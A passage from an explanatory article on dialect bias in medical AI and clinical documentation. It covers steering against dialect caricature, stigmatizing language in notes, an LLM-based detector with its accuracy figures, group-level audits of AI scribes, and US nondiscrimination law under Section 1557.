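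Steering seems to reduce this kind of caricature. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which was which. They flagged 35.2% of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 5.1% of the steered ones. All three were on the research team, so an outside panel should repeat the comparison.

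For a medical chatbot, the safest default is probably to understand the patient's dialect and answer in plain standard English, with an option to change that. This spares patients who didn't ask for it a bad imitation of their dialect when they are describing symptoms such as chest pain.

### How a note can discredit a patient

A note can harm a patient even when every word in it is accurate. Compare two invented entries:

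- Intermittent chest pain since Tuesday, worse on stairs.
- Patient claims her chest "be hurting" since Tuesday, worse on stairs.

Both notes report the same symptom, but in the second, the word "claims" casts doubt on the patient's account, and the quotation marks invite readers to judge her grammar. The next doctor may take her pain less seriously.

Beach and colleagues (2021) looked for three such signals in notes from an internal medicine clinic at an academic hospital: wording that reports the history as hearsay, quotations from the patient, and words that express doubt. According to the later paper *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, notes about Black patients contained more of all three. Philosophers call the underlying wrong testimonial injustice, meaning that a listener believes someone less because of prejudice.

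*Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* found a similar pattern in 54,936 hospital admission notes by 1,249 clinicians. Most of the notes contained language that expressed doubt, and notes about Black patients were more likely to contain it than notes about White patients. Such a word proves little by itself, because doctors have written that patients "deny" or "complain of" symptoms for nearly 200 years, often without meaning to express doubt. The difference between groups is harder to dismiss. Both studies compared patients by race, so they don't show whether doctors doubt a patient more for speaking in dialect.

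Once a doubtful account is in the record, it tends to stay there. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of emergency department assessments, describes a patient whose suicide attempt was recorded as "impulsive", although she disagreed. Staff who read that later may underestimate her risk. An AI scribe trained on such notes could repeat this kind of description in every note it drafts.

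This conflicts with the intake example, which keeps the patient's exact words. Quotation can preserve meaning or signal disbelief, depending on how a clinician uses it. One way to preserve meaning without signalling disbelief is to quote every patient in whole sentences, in a labelled field, and to write the rest of the note in neutral terms. If clinicians quote only some patients, or only the nonstandard words, readers will notice the speech rather than the symptom. A hospital could test its layout by showing clinicians the same history in several formats and asking how believable the patient seems.

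### Software that flags stigmatizing words

A model can also check notes for language that discredits patients. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, trained Llama-3-8B on intensive care notes to find stigmatizing terms about addiction. The most common were "etoh abuse" (short for alcohol abuse) and "alcohol abuse". The team compared the trained model with a simple word list. The scores below average the F1 for stigmatizing notes and the F1 for all others:

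| Notes tested | Word list | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Same database, half of them stigmatizing | 0.680 | 0.970 |
| Same database, only notes containing a listed term | 0.340 | 0.896 |
| Another health system, half of them stigmatizing | 0.849 | 0.978 |
| Another health system, all 288,130 notes | 0.699 | 0.759 |

As the second row shows, a word list used without context flags a "junky" cough as if the word were an insult to someone who uses drugs.

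The last row is the closest to everyday use, since only 0.72% of the notes there were stigmatizing. The score of 0.759 still overstates how well the model finds stigmatizing notes, because half of it comes from ordinary notes, which are easy to get right. The last two rows imply that the model would find about 2,000 of the 2,072 stigmatizing notes but would flag about 5,600 notes in total, so only about 36% of its flags would be correct. Most of Gemini's "smack" flags were wrong for the same reason. Some of the apparent false alarms may be justified, though. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 of them from the first database and found that ten contained stigmatizing language that the original labels had missed.

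At that rate, the tool is better suited to prompting a clinician to look again than to changing notes by itself. The team trained it to find stigma about substance use, so it doesn't cover quotation marks or words like "claims". Prevention may be easier in notes that a model drafts. Sethi and colleagues cite a study of 14 models in which adding guidelines on respectful language to the prompt reduced stigmatizing terms by almost 30%.

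A tool that flags stigmatizing language should check what clinicians and models write but leave patients' own words unchanged. If a patient writes "I'm an addict and I need help," replacing "an addict" with "a person with a substance use disorder" would correct the patient's own choice of word, even if the change was meant to show respect.

### Should software detect a patient's dialect?

Detecting how a patient writes could help a clinic route a patient's message in Nigerian Pidgin to a nurse who speaks it, or convert romanized Hindi before triage. But a program that labels dialect may in effect label race, region or class, and the patient may never know.

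The labels can also be wrong, as the message about a lump in Tang and colleagues' study suggests. Even a correct label isn't always safe, since Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made models judge the writer more harshly.

Detecting a script is much less risky, since software can recognize Roman letters without guessing anything about the writer. For dialect, a clinic could ask all patients how they would like to communicate, much as it asks whether they need an interpreter. This would fit the preference for choice that Sandoval's team found, but patients who expect prejudice may not want to answer.

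### Checking results for each group

Hospitals need some information about patients' speech to find out whether a system fails particular groups. In *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025), the Columbia University nursing researcher Maxim Topaz advises practices to do their own audits instead of waiting for vendors. Staff should compare AI-written notes with what people said, track errors by patient group, and ask patients whether the notes match the conversation. Topaz also wants contracts to require regular accuracy reports by race, ethnicity, primary language and accent.

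Small audits can mislead. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 10% of notes for one group and 20% for another. A practice that checked 20 notes from each group would expect to find serious errors in two notes from the first and four from the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it would need about 200 notes per group. Small practices would have to pool their results or rely on the vendor's results.

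An audit should also include notes written by clinicians. Topaz reports that clinicians did not document about half of the problems that patients raised aloud, so an AI scribe could miss many problems and still improve on clinicians' notes. Patients who agree to have their dialect recorded for an audit should also know that this information will stay out of the model's prompt because it could change the model's answer.

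### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", including AI, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* adds that organizations must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when using these tools.

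Those duties survived an October 2025 federal court ruling that struck down the parts of the rule on gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, and the sections on decision tools (92.210) and language access (92.201) are not among them. HHS, the US health department, said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections for race and national origin.

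The language access section also requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A medical message full of idioms seems to meet at least one of these conditions. But the section protects people with limited English proficiency, so it wouldn't normally help someone who speaks AAE or Appalachian English.

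Those patients would have to rely on the general ban on discrimination, which doesn't mention dialect, and argue that a model that performs worse on their dialect discriminates by race or national origin. That argument probably became harder to make in July 2026, when HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Under disparate impact, a practice could be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate, as would be the case with most dialect errors.

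LeadingAge (2026) says that the change is limited to Title VI, so it doesn't directly repeal the rule on decision tools. However, Section 1557's protections for race and national origin come from Title VI, and courts may have to decide how much of the effects-based approach remains. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. A hospital that finds its model misses more emergencies among Black patients and keeps using it unchanged would find it harder to argue that the gap is unintentional.
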